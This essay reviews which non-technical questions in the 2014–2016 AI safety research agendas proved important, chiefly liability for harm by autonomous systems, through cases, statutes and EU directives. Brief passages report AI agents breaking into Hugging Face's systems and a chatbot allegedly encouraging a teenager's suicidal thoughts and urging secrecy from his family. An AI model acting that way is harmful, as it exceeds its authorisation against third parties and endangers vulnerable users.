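# Which early non-technical questions about AI safety turned out to matter

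## The research agendas of 2014 to 2016 and how to judge their questions

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of it. Much of the work is technical. Researchers test AI systems, look for the causes of bad behaviour and try to build systems that do what people intend. Other questions call for lawyers, economists and social scientists, such as who pays when a machine injures somebody, which jobs machines will take over and when, and whether states can ban weapons that pick their own targets. Between 2014 and 2016, some computer scientists included such questions in research agendas, which are lists of problems they hoped others would work on. We can now check those lists against more than ten years of lawsuits, statutes, treaty talks and economic data.

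AI in 2015 was narrow, meaning that each program did only the job engineers had trained it to do. Programs could recognise objects in photographs, transcribe speech, translate with many mistakes and play Atari video games, and a few companies were testing fleets of self-driving cars on public roads. Many programs were also fragile. Fuxin Li, whose proposal on image recognition appears in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, pointed out that good results took months of manual tuning, and that changes to a picture invisible to the eye could sharply raise the error rate. Andreu Perez, Deligianni and colleagues (2018) still described the technology as "limited to very specific applications" in *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*.

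The general-purpose models of 2026, such as large language models, handle many kinds of task, from drafting contracts to writing software, though nobody built them for any one task. By April 2026 such models were beating human baselines on doctoral-level science questions and competition mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026).

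### The documents

The earliest of the lists grew out of a panel that Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, commissioned in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. One of the panel's three groups dealt with legal and ethical problems. In *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) recounts how he came to think that such subjects needed to be studied more than once, and how he persuaded Stanford University to host a hundred-year study. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) has a standing committee that recruits a new panel every five years to write a report.

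Horvitz offered 18 topics as "a sampling" of what the panels might study. Some are scientific, such as neuroscience, the philosophy of mind and the verification of safe behaviour. About ten concern society: privacy, democracy, law, ethics, economics, warfare, crime, the psychology of living with smart machines, public understanding, and the slow arrival of useful AI in fields such as health care. The study is still running, and AI100 says it returns to "the same standing questions" each time.

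The most widely followed document came a few months after Horvitz's proposal. From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a young Boston non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" in San Juan, Puerto Rico. AI researchers from universities and companies met experts in economics, law and ethics. No journalists attended, and participants could not repeat one another's remarks without permission, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015).

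Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) drew up *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* with comments from the people at that meeting. It is best called the 2015 agenda, since *AI Magazine* first printed it in that year. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Daniel Dewey was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, is president of the Future of Life Institute. János Kramár and Richard Mallah contributed heavily to the first draft.

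More than 8,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter in support, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, the machine-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Signing committed people to little. They agreed that research on making AI robust and beneficial was "both important and timely", but took no position on any law.

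Russell and colleagues grouped their non-technical questions under nine headings, four in economics and five in law and ethics. Most of these headings have a counterpart among Horvitz's topics.

| Heading in the 2015 agenda | Central question | Nearest topic in Horvitz's list |
|---|---|---|
| Labour market forecasting | When, and in what order, will machines take over various jobs, and what will happen to wages? | Economics |
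| Other market disruptions | Which markets, such as finance and insurance, could AI upset? | Economics |
| Policy for managing adverse effects | Which policies, from retraining to a basic income, would help an automated society to flourish? | Economics, loosely |
| Economic measures | Do figures such as GDP per head capture the gains and losses from automation? | None |
| Liability and law for autonomous vehicles | Which legal framework would best secure the safety benefits of self-driving cars and drones? | Law |
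| Machine ethics | How should a vehicle weigh a small chance of injury against a near-certain material loss? | Ethics |
| Autonomous weapons | Can such weapons comply with humanitarian law, and can states define and ban them? | AI and warfare |
| Privacy | How does the right to privacy apply when machines can interpret surveillance data? | Privacy and machine intelligence |
| Professional ethics | What part should computer scientists play in the law and ethics of AI? | None |

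After the nine headings, Russell and colleagues asked more generally which policies deserve study and what criteria to use in choosing among them. The criteria they suggested included whether a policy can be enforced, whether outsiders can verify compliance, and whether it avoids stifling useful technology.

The narrowness of AI at the time influenced all this. Russell and colleagues used vehicles, trading programs and weapons as examples of autonomous systems, all of which have an identifiable owner, a set task and, mostly, an obvious place where the damage happens.

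All nine headings also stand in the short-term half of the agenda, so its questions for lawyers and economists concern the machines of the day. The long-term half deals with systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks, and it leaves them almost entirely to engineers. Its four headings are technical: verification, validity, security and control.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, later argued that this way of sorting research conflates how advanced the AI is with how distant, how certain and how extreme its effects are. Researchers can study the distant effects of present systems, or the near-term effects of somewhat more advanced ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers had neglected the middle ground, such as what a sector might look like in five to ten years. They were writing about the field as a whole, but the description fits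 this agenda. General-purpose models arrived roughly five to ten years after 2015, so if Prunkl and Whittlestone are right, we would expect to find the agenda's gaps in that period.

Some of the middle ground does appear in a longer document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which the Future of Life Institute published alongside its call for grant proposals in early 2015. The survey reuses much of the text of the 2015 agenda and adds suggestions from people associated with the institute and from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley research group that works on controlling very advanced AI.

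They turned the economic part into 16 numbered questions. In one, they asked how far ahead one can predict that machines will take over most of an industry: "20 years ahead? 10 years? 6 months? Not at all?" They left the wording of the part on law and ethics almost unchanged. At the end they added several pages on forecasting and policy, where they asked what would lead governments to ban or nationalise AI projects, whether a large project could stay secret, and how the public would react to self-driving taxis.

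The compilers wrote that some of their questions would surely prove "less useful or timely than others" and that important ones were missing. They encouraged applicants to propose relevant topics that nobody at the institute had thought of.

### The 2015 grants

After the conference, Musk promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million, of which it planned to spend about $6 million on a first round of research. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had recently made AI risk one of its priorities, added $1,186,000 because it thought promising proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The institute chose 37 of nearly 300 applicants and announced awards of about $7 million, although its later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million.

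Going by the published summaries, 11 of the 37 awards paid for work that was mainly not technical: eight research projects, one policy centre and two sets of meetings. Their subjects, with the lead researchers, were:

- liability for harm done by autonomous agents (Peter Asaro)
- tax and subsidy policy on the way to a fully automated economy (Michael Webb)
- the stability of financial markets in which programs do the trading (Michael Wellman)
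- "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, the disputed standard that a person must have real influence over each use of force (Heather Roff)
- a code of ethics for AI research (Michael Wooldridge)
- when human-level AI might arrive and what would follow (Katja Grace)
- the paths by which people might build superintelligent AI, and what governments could do about them (Seth Baum)
- how to divide effort between near and distant safety problems (Owen Cotton-Barratt)
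- government and industry policy for the longer term, at a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre (Nick Bostrom)
- AI and the future of work, at a summit in Washington (Moshe Vardi)
- the control of autonomous machines, at a series of workshops (Wendell Wallach)

The count depends on which projects are included. Adding two awards for training programmes in careful reasoning would bring it to 13. A few computer scientists used ideas from philosophy or economics for technical ends, including Vincent Conitzer, who wanted to build moral judgment into software. A year and a half later, Open Philanthropy counted only six projects on policy and strategy.

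Most of the sums were modest, except for the $1.5 million recommended for the policy centre, about a fifth of the total. Vardi's summit was to get $69,000. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reported an award of $49,310, enough to fund a part-time forecasting researcher for about a year.

The grants also covered the nine headings unevenly. Liability, weapons, financial markets, economic policy and professional ethics each had a project. Funding for machine ethics went to computer scientists. Nobody received an award to study privacy law or better economic measures, and the only award devoted to the future of work paid for a one-day meeting.

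### Three tests

A question can turn out to matter in at least three senses, and it may matter a lot in one and little in another. To see the difference, suppose that in 2015 a researcher asked who should pay when a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian.

The most lenient test is whether the subject became a real dispute, in which people with something to lose went to court, passed laws, went on strike or negotiated treaties. A question about delivery robots, for example, passes if the robots fill the pavements and the city council repeatedly debates them, but fails if they never leave the warehouse. Conferences and newspaper articles are weak evidence of such a dispute, since people can hold conferences and write articles for years about a danger that never arrives.

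Asking the specific question that a later dispute will raise is harder than picking the right subject. Suppose the robots do fill the pavements but rarely hit anyone. They stop on kerb ramps, and wheelchair users sue for access. A researcher who had spent five years on collision law would have picked the right subject but the wrong question, and would have little to offer the judge. This test has to be applied to each question separately, because some questions under a heading could fit the later dispute closely and others not at all. Under autonomous weapons alone, Russell and colleagues ask about ten questions, on definitions, enforcement, the chain of command, accidental wars, use by terrorists and more.

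Another test is whether research answered the question and anybody used the answer. Suppose the robots do knock people down, and a law professor works out that compulsory insurance would pay victims faster than lawsuits. If the council adopts her scheme and cites her article, the question passes. If the council copies its by-law on dogs instead, the question identified a real problem but the research changed nothing. A pass needs an answer definite enough to act on, and a trace of its use in a statute, a ruling, a negotiating text or a company's rules. A question may fail simply because nobody paid for the work, as with privacy in the 2015 grants.

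These verdicts are as of December 2026. A question about machines that do not yet exist is still open rather than failed.

### The traps of hindsight

Some questions were so broad that they were almost certain to matter, so asking them showed little foresight. Horvitz, for example, asked what ethical challenges might come up as AI systems became more competent and people found new uses for them. In the same paragraph, he asked whether systems that sound like people on the telephone should have to disclose that they are automated. That question might not have mattered, because synthetic voices could have stayed obviously mechanical, or callers might not have minded.

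The liability question in the 2015 agenda is also specific enough to be wrong. Russell and colleagues imagined that self-driving cars would halve the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, and that carmakers might get "20,000 lawsuits" for it instead of thank-you notes. The defendant, the kind of harm and the rough number could each be mistaken.

A long list of questions has much the same effect as a broad question. Among 18 topics, or dozens of numbered questions, a few will turn out to matter by luck. A fair judge reads each question in its narrowest wording and counts the ones that didn't matter as well as the ones that did.

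Research can also get too much credit for a subject's rise. By the institute's own figures, the 2015 grants had led after a year and a half to 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended, but Open Philanthropy was unsure how large the benefits had been. It thought a Pentagon research programme on explainable AI might be connected with the grants, but had no specific information that it was. The evidence of influence was better for a call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation. An official there had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell argued for including language like that of the institute's own call. Even this shows only influence on what other people studied, not on a law or a court.

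Some of the research would probably have gone ahead without any agenda. Open Philanthropy thought this was true of at least some of the policy projects, and the acknowledgements in the 2015 agenda suggest the same. Russell and colleagues thanked Michael Osborne, Ryan Calo and Heather Roff for their comments, and also cited Osborne on automation, Calo on a federal robotics commission and Roff on autonomous weapons. Some of the questions therefore came from people who were already working on them, so their later papers are poor evidence that the agenda prompted any research.

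A question can also look like a miss because researchers answered it so early and so well that the dispute never broke out. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* takes such a case as its model. It credits the policies that biologists worked out at the 1975 Asilomar conference with helping to keep recombinant DNA research safe without holding it back. When a question is no longer discussed, it is therefore worth checking whether somebody settled it or whether it never arose.

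Another difficulty is that some authors also campaign. In January 2015 Russell and colleagues asked, in neutral terms, whether states could define autonomous weapons precisely enough to ban them, and whether such a ban was enforceable. By August the Future of Life Institute had published another open letter, which called for a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and Russell had presented it at an international AI conference in Buenos Aires, according to the institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015). Meanwhile, a group of economists and business leaders, inspired by the Puerto Rico meeting, had issued their own letter proposing specific economic policies. The institute has kept campaigning since, and in November 2026 it told subscribers that it had filed a brief as an outside party in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI.

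Others from the same circle went on to build AI. Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, who both signed the January letter, helped found OpenAI that December. Dario Amodei, who sat on the panel that reviewed the grant proposals, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

The resulting disputes are still real, but this makes them weaker evidence of foresight, because a person who predicts an argument and then starts it has not predicted very much. Better evidence comes from people with no tie to the agendas, such as an injured pedestrian who sues a carmaker or a defence ministry that had never heard of the Puerto Rico conference. If they ended up fighting over the same question, the agendas had anticipated a dispute that would have happened without them.

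## Who is liable when an autonomous system does harm

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Russell and colleagues worried that it would fall heavily on carmakers, who might face 20,000 lawsuits over the deaths that self-driving cars failed to prevent. They also asked whether lawyers should handle AI under "cyberlaw", the existing law on software and the internet, or treat it separately.

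The worry makes economic sense, because a manufacturer that considered only its own finances might not release a car that would save lives. People saved by the software never find out, so they don't know to thank the manufacturer. But the families of people it kills know whom to sue, and the defendant is a company worth billions rather than a motorist with a modest insurance policy.

### One crash under different rules

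Whether that happens depends on what a victim has to prove. *Machines Without Principals* (Vladeck, 2014) illustrates this with a real crash. Mrs Arnold hurried into Canal Street in New Orleans without looking, and Mr Reuther hit her with his car while turning left. She sued him for negligence, the failure to take the care a reasonable person would take. She admitted being careless but argued that he had had the last clear chance to avoid the collision. In 1957 a Louisiana appeal court found for Reuther. The judges wrote that a human being "is not a mechanical robot" and needs a fraction of a second to react.

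If a driverless car took Reuther's place, that excuse would no longer apply. Mrs Arnold would sue the manufacturer, and the court would look at how the product performed instead of how a person behaved. A manufacturing defect would be her easiest case. If a laser sensor on this particular car fell short of the maker's own specification and the fault contributed to the crash, she would win even if the factory had been careful. Lawyers call this strict liability.

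A design defect is harder to prove, since every car of the model has it and the maker intended the car to be that way. Some American courts ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm at an acceptable cost. In Vladeck's first example, the industry standard is to avoid anything the sensors detect 12 feet away, and the car detected Mrs Arnold at 15 feet but hit her anyway. She would probably win under either test. In his second, the standard is 15 feet and the car detected her at 12, so hardly any car on the market could have stopped in time. She would need an engineer to testify that a shorter stopping distance was feasible and an economist to testify that it was worth the money, and the manufacturer would hire experts to contradict both.

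A maker can also be liable for failing to warn buyers or teach them how to use the product safely. Lawyers have since relied heavily on this rule.

Vladeck thinks ordinary product law can handle the cases so far. The difficult case for him is a crash that nobody can explain. The designers have instructed the car to put avoiding people above everything else, even if it has to swerve into a wall that its passengers would survive hitting. It brakes gently instead and hits Mrs Arnold. No part has failed, and a jury might even think the car made a sensible choice. For such cases Vladeck wants strict liability without proof of a defect, which amounts to court-ordered insurance. He argues that the victim did nothing to cause the malfunction, that the makers can spread the cost through their prices, and that a trial over an inexplicable failure would be very expensive for everyone. He also thinks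 companies innovate more readily when they can predict their liability costs.

Vladeck hesitates to hold the carmaker solely liable, since another firm may have supplied the sensors or the code. He would have all the firms that contributed to the car share the liability. Alternatively, legislators could make the car a legal person that holds its own insurance policy, with a switch that disables the car if the policy lapses.

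By 2014 one specialist, Vladeck, had concluded that existing law could deal with nearly every driverless crash. He conceded that the exceptions may never occur, because courts are willing to infer a defect from a pattern of failures. Toyota, for example, received more than 60,000 complaints about cars that suddenly accelerated. Engineers never isolated the cause, but an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million over one crash, and Toyota paid $1.3 billion to settle owners' claims for lost value.

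### The price of 20,000 lawsuits

If courts made manufacturers pay for all 20,000 deaths remaining in the 2015 forecast, at an assumed average of $5 million each, the total would be $100 billion a year. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so that is about 3 cents a mile, or roughly $4,700 over a car's life of 150,000 miles. The maker could add that amount to the car's price.

Society already bears much of this cost. Drivers, their insurers and bereaved families now pay for twice as many deaths, and the lawsuits would move part of that cost to the carmakers. The sum also assumes that the maker loses every case, including ones like Mrs Arnold's second.

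It leaves out injuries, however. Vladeck cites 2.2 million injuries and 32,000 deaths for 2011, and that death toll is well below the agenda's round figure of 40,000. If half the injuries remained and each cost the makers an assumed $50,000, that would add $55 billion, or just under 2 cents a mile. Raising the price of a death to $13 million, about what the US Department of Transportation uses when it weighs safety rules, brings the cost of deaths alone to 8 cents a mile. These amounts are noticeable, but people pay much more per mile to own and run a car.

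The average cost of liability would therefore not block the technology, but the variation in that cost might. A start-up whose cars have covered 10 million miles would have collected about $310,000 at roughly 3 cents a mile, and a single $5 million judgment is 16 times that. Large companies can absorb such a loss, but small ones need insurance, which is hard to price before anybody has much data. The main danger in 2015 was to new entrants with small fleets, and the agenda's image of 20,000 lawsuits is misleading on this point.

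Some of the parties most affected by the question of liability were calm about it. Volvo's chief executive announced in October 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. The American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' association whose members would bring the suits, also saw no need for an overhaul and trusted the courts to adapt. Its report *Driven to Safety* (2017) rejected no-fault insurance and immunity for manufacturers as ideas that had mostly failed before, but allowed that strict liability might one day prove the most efficient system.

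### Whether robots need law of their own

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, took up the agenda's other question, about cyberlaw. When computers began to lose people's work, he notes, American courts quickly limited what software makers had to pay, largely through the economic loss doctrine, which bars most negligence claims for purely financial harm. In 1996 Congress went further with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from liability for what their users post.

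Calo (2015) pointed out in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* that protecting software makers from liability made sense because only information was at stake. Nobody thinks of suing Microsoft when Word freezes and destroys a manuscript. But a robot running equally faulty code can break somebody's leg, and the economic loss doctrine does not shield its maker from liability for physical injury. Calo expected the old compromises to fail over the following decades. He thought Congress would find it hard to give robot makers the same immunity as websites, since people could get hurt and free speech would hardly be at issue.

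Calo's other concern was emergence, his term for useful behaviour that nobody programmed step by step. In a negligence case, a court asks what the defendant should have foreseen, but engineers build these systems to find solutions nobody foresaw. A delivery robot might injure someone while taking a route its owner never imagined, with nobody clearly at fault.

Even the doctrine that helped Toyota's customers could fail here. It dates from a Victorian case about a barrel that fell from a warehouse window, and it lets a court infer negligence from the accident itself if the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the damage. If several robots with different makers and programmers help diagnose and treat a hospital patient, perhaps nobody has exclusive control.

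Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at the New School in New York, received $116,974 from the 2015 grants to study what he called "the liability problem". In *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Asaro (2016) traces the problem to two features that cause little difficulty separately. The first is unpredictability, especially in systems that keep learning after release. Courts can deal with this on its own by holding whoever introduced the risk responsible. The second is that the systems act on their own without being legal persons. When a system with both features does something unexpected, a victim may find neither a careless user nor a machine that can be sued.

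Asaro then goes through the remedies lawyers already have and finds a drawback in each:

- Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole sum from any one of the responsible parties. Rich manufacturers would respond by locking their products so that nobody could modify them, at the expense of hobbyists and open-source programmers.
- Strict liability is the rule for people who keep tigers. Applied to AI, it would restrict development to large companies in very profitable fields, and useful products would come late or never.
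- Insurance needs actuaries who can estimate the risk, which is difficult when the machine can change after the sale.

He thinks that banning such systems would forfeit their benefits, and that leaving victims uncompensated would turn the public against the technology. He proposes rethinking the concepts of agency, causation and responsibility, but admits that it is not yet clear how this might work. The grant was also meant to produce a book with policy recommendations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Regulating Autonomous Artificial Agents*. The 2016 paper describes the problem well but contains nothing that a legislator could enact.

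In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015), the lawyer Matthew Scherer proposes regulating AI indirectly through "differential tort liability" (tort law covers civil wrongs such as negligence). A public agency would certify AI systems as safe, but certification would be voluntary. Makers of certified systems would be liable only for negligence, while anyone who sold an uncertified system would face strict liability, which applies even without negligence. The scheme depends on the agency knowing how to recognise a safe system, which even developers find difficult.

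All four authors wrote within about two years of one another. Only Asaro's work came out of the 2015 grants, and Vladeck's essay and Calo's article were under way before the Puerto Rico conference.

### Cars in court

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and kept losing track of where she was heading. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and they had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking when it was driving itself.

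This was very close to Mrs Arnold's case and could have supported a strong design-defect claim, but no court ever ruled on it. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company and charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Asaro had feared that nobody would be responsible. In Tempe the authorities did hold someone responsible, but she arguably had the least power over the design.

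Five years later in San Francisco, a human driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise reportedly paid her at least $8 million, but regulators' actions and lost trust did the company far more damage. California suspended its permits, partly because officials believed it had withheld information about the dragging, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

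The largest verdict involved a car that still needed a driver. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle with two young people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami set compensation at $129 million and found Tesla one-third responsible. It added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, so Tesla owed about $243 million.

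The plaintiffs argued that the design was defective and the warnings inadequate. They said Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it had not designed the system for, and that its marketing encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, which left Tesla to pursue an appeal.

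If each of the 20,000 deaths cost that much, makers would owe about $1.50 a mile, enough to keep most driverless cars off the road. But four-fifths of the award punished Tesla for its conduct, and a careful maker would not expect to pay that part. The case also involved a half-automated car, in which the driver and the program each depended too much on the other, so the jury was not punishing a carmaker for saving lives imperfectly. Russell and colleagues mention the handover between driver and machine in the agenda, but as an engineering problem and not under liability.

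Britain has come closest to answering the question as they posed it. Under a 2018 act, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and can then recover the money from the manufacturer, so an injured pedestrian does not have to hire experts to find the defect. In a footnote, Vladeck had mentioned compulsory insurance by owners as a simple fallback. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how each authorised car drives, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the car is in control. Ministers must set a safety standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. The act followed several years of work by the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, the public bodies that review the law, so in this case legal research did lead to legislation. The government aims to implement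 the whole system in 2027.

The forecast of safer cars has held up well so far. Waymo, the Google sister company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, found that its cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer injuries to pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities over its first 56.7 million miles without a human driver. By September 2025 the total was 127 million miles, and the reduction in serious-injury crashes was about 90 per cent. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, counted two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers.

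Waymo was involved in all these comparisons, and they depend on how well the analysts matched the roads and accounted for minor human crashes that nobody reported. Even so, the differences are too large for such errors to explain easily. There is much less evidence about deaths. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so 127 million miles of average human driving would produce only one or two.

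In January 2026 a child ran out from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car hit her at under 6 miles an hour, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 miles an hour and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. Federal regulators still opened an investigation. That supports Vladeck's prediction that courts would judge a driverless car by what such a car should achieve, and would not excuse it because it did better than Mr Reuther.

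Nobody can yet say whether the forecast of 20,000 lawsuits was right, because it assumed that driverless cars had already halved American road deaths, which has not happened. Waymo's cars have driven 127 million miles over several years, about one mile for every 25,000 that Americans drive in a single year.

### Europe makes software a product

Over the same period, European lawmakers took up liability for software of every kind. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would still have required claimants to prove fault but made it easier to do so. Suppose a clinic feeds a diagnostic program scans of a type the maker has warned against, and the program misses a tumour. The patient would still have had to prove the clinic's mistake and the harm from the missed diagnosis. The court could then have presumed that the mistake caused the program to miss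 the tumour, unless the clinic showed otherwise. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and presumed a breach of duty if they refused.

This dealt with a weakness in Asaro's position and in the law, since a victim may know that a company behaved badly and still be unable to show what happened inside the program. The proposal never became law, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw it because it saw no prospect of agreement among the member states and Parliament. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, connects the withdrawal with the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

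A companion measure did pass in 2024, when the EU replaced its 1985 rules on defective products with a directive that member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, which had been in doubt. A company that develops an AI agent, or sells one under its own brand, counts as the manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. If a defect causes injury, psychological harm or the loss of private data, the company must pay even if it was not careless, and its terms of service cannot exclude this liability.

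The victim still has to show a defect, but courts may presume one when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must also consider its ability to keep learning after release. Asaro had singled out such systems as the difficult case. European lawmakers told courts that a maker does not escape responsibility just because its product changed by itself, and they did so without redefining agency or making machines into persons.

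The directive does not cover purely financial losses, and businesses cannot claim under it. It therefore does not help someone whose AI shopping assistant, the case Asaro had in mind in 2016, wastes their money. This is now a practical problem. ActuIA reports that on 13 October 2026 the bank JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an AI agent their login details.

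Recent incidents have revived the argument over the abandoned proposal. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the Commission began looking into agent hacks involving OpenAI and Anthropic. In the European Parliament on 22 October, the parties that normally support the Commission's president split over what to do, according to Stanciuc. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes, and asked for a liability act covering the testing of AI as well as its sale. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the EU AI Act already provided a full set of rules, some of which had not yet taken effect.

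The EU's AI Act lets regulators demand information from developers and fine them, though the European Commission gained those powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026. Fines go to public funds and do not compensate a company that an agent has hacked. The EU's new product liability rules would not help the company either, because they do not cover losses to businesses and the developer may not have put the agent on the market.

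Several members of the Parliament have made this complaint in public. Risto Uuk, who follows the debate for the Future of Life Institute, told Jahangir (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026) that van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and a few others think the incidents point to gaps in the law.

### Chatbots and suicide in American courts

American families have sued chatbot makers over the deaths of their children. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbot characters on the app Character.AI. That October she sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, which had close ties to the company. She claimed strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, as well as negligence, wrongful death and unfair trade practices.

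Mrs Arnold's lawyers would have recognised her claims but not the defence. Character Technologies argued that the bot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Precedent supported this argument, because courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. Calo mentions an encyclopedia of mushrooms that misled its readers about which ones were poisonous. Those readers could not sue the publisher under product law.

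In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case proceed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Conway's ruling was preliminary, and because of the settlement no jury decided whether the design was defective or caused the boy's death.

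Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, encouraged his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence, and they accuse OpenAI of rushing the model's release. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that he had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits against the company followed that month, some over the suicides of adults. As of early 2026, no jury had heard the Raines' case.

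The families may find it harder to prove causation than to show that the system is a product. Courts have traditionally regarded suicide as a person's own act, so they do not treat an earlier wrong as the legal cause of the death. They make exceptions where the defendant had a special duty of care or should have foreseen the danger. Families can argue that a company which monitors conversations for signs of self-harm has foreseen that danger. The companies can reply that many users were already ill, and that a record of one long conversation does not show what would have happened without the conversation.

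The chatbot cases don't fit Calo's distinction between information and physical harm. Chatbots have no bodies and produce only words, but the families say those words led to deaths, and free speech is central to the defence. Calo expected liability to grow as software acquired bodies, because it could then injure people and free speech would no longer be much of a defence. He came closer to anticipating these cases when he observed that people respond to machines as though they were social beings, though he was thinking mainly of robots.

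In June 2025 US Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, which would protect AI developers from some suits over tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, provided the developers published details of how their models worked. This resembles Scherer's bargain of lighter liability in return for meeting a standard, but with publication instead of certification. In September Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would instead define AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. Both bills were still proposals at the start of 2026.

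California has gone further. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The rule directly addresses Asaro's fear that no one would be held responsible for what an autonomous agent did.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues against wider liability in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025). It says that new American industries have often flourished where liability was limited, from rocket launches to social media, and above all in software. The examples are real, but they do not show that limited liability caused the success, and the families' lawyers could cite social media as a reason for wider liability. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, argues that because there is so little regulation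 before release, ordinary tort law will largely govern the most advanced AI for the time being. He offers a qualified defence of negligence as a way to do this.

### Whether the question was well aimed

There is a good case that this question mattered. The UK, the EU and California have all changed the law on who pays when an automated system does harm, and bereaved parents have taken the matter to court. The agenda's cyberlaw question, whether the old protections for software should cover AI, looks especially well chosen. Judge Conway had to decide something close to it, and the EU's new directive settles it for injuries to individuals.

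Early discussion of liability covered shopping programs as well as cars. Schneier on Security's *When Thinking Machines Break the Law* (2015) describes an art project in which a program spent $100 in bitcoin every week on random goods from an anonymous online market. The program bought ten ecstasy tablets and a fake Hungarian passport. Asaro cites the same project, and his grant proposal named shopping assistants before self-driving cars.

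The first argument against counting this question among those that mattered is its wording. Russell and colleagues put it under "autonomous vehicles", with carmakers as defendants and crashes as the harm. Anyone who took that literally would have spent years on a product that existing law, by Vladeck's account, could already nearly handle. Manufacturers have paid claims, Britain has arranged insurance, and liability has not stopped robotaxis from operating. The heading did not cover whether words can be a defective product or how to prove that a conversation caused a death.

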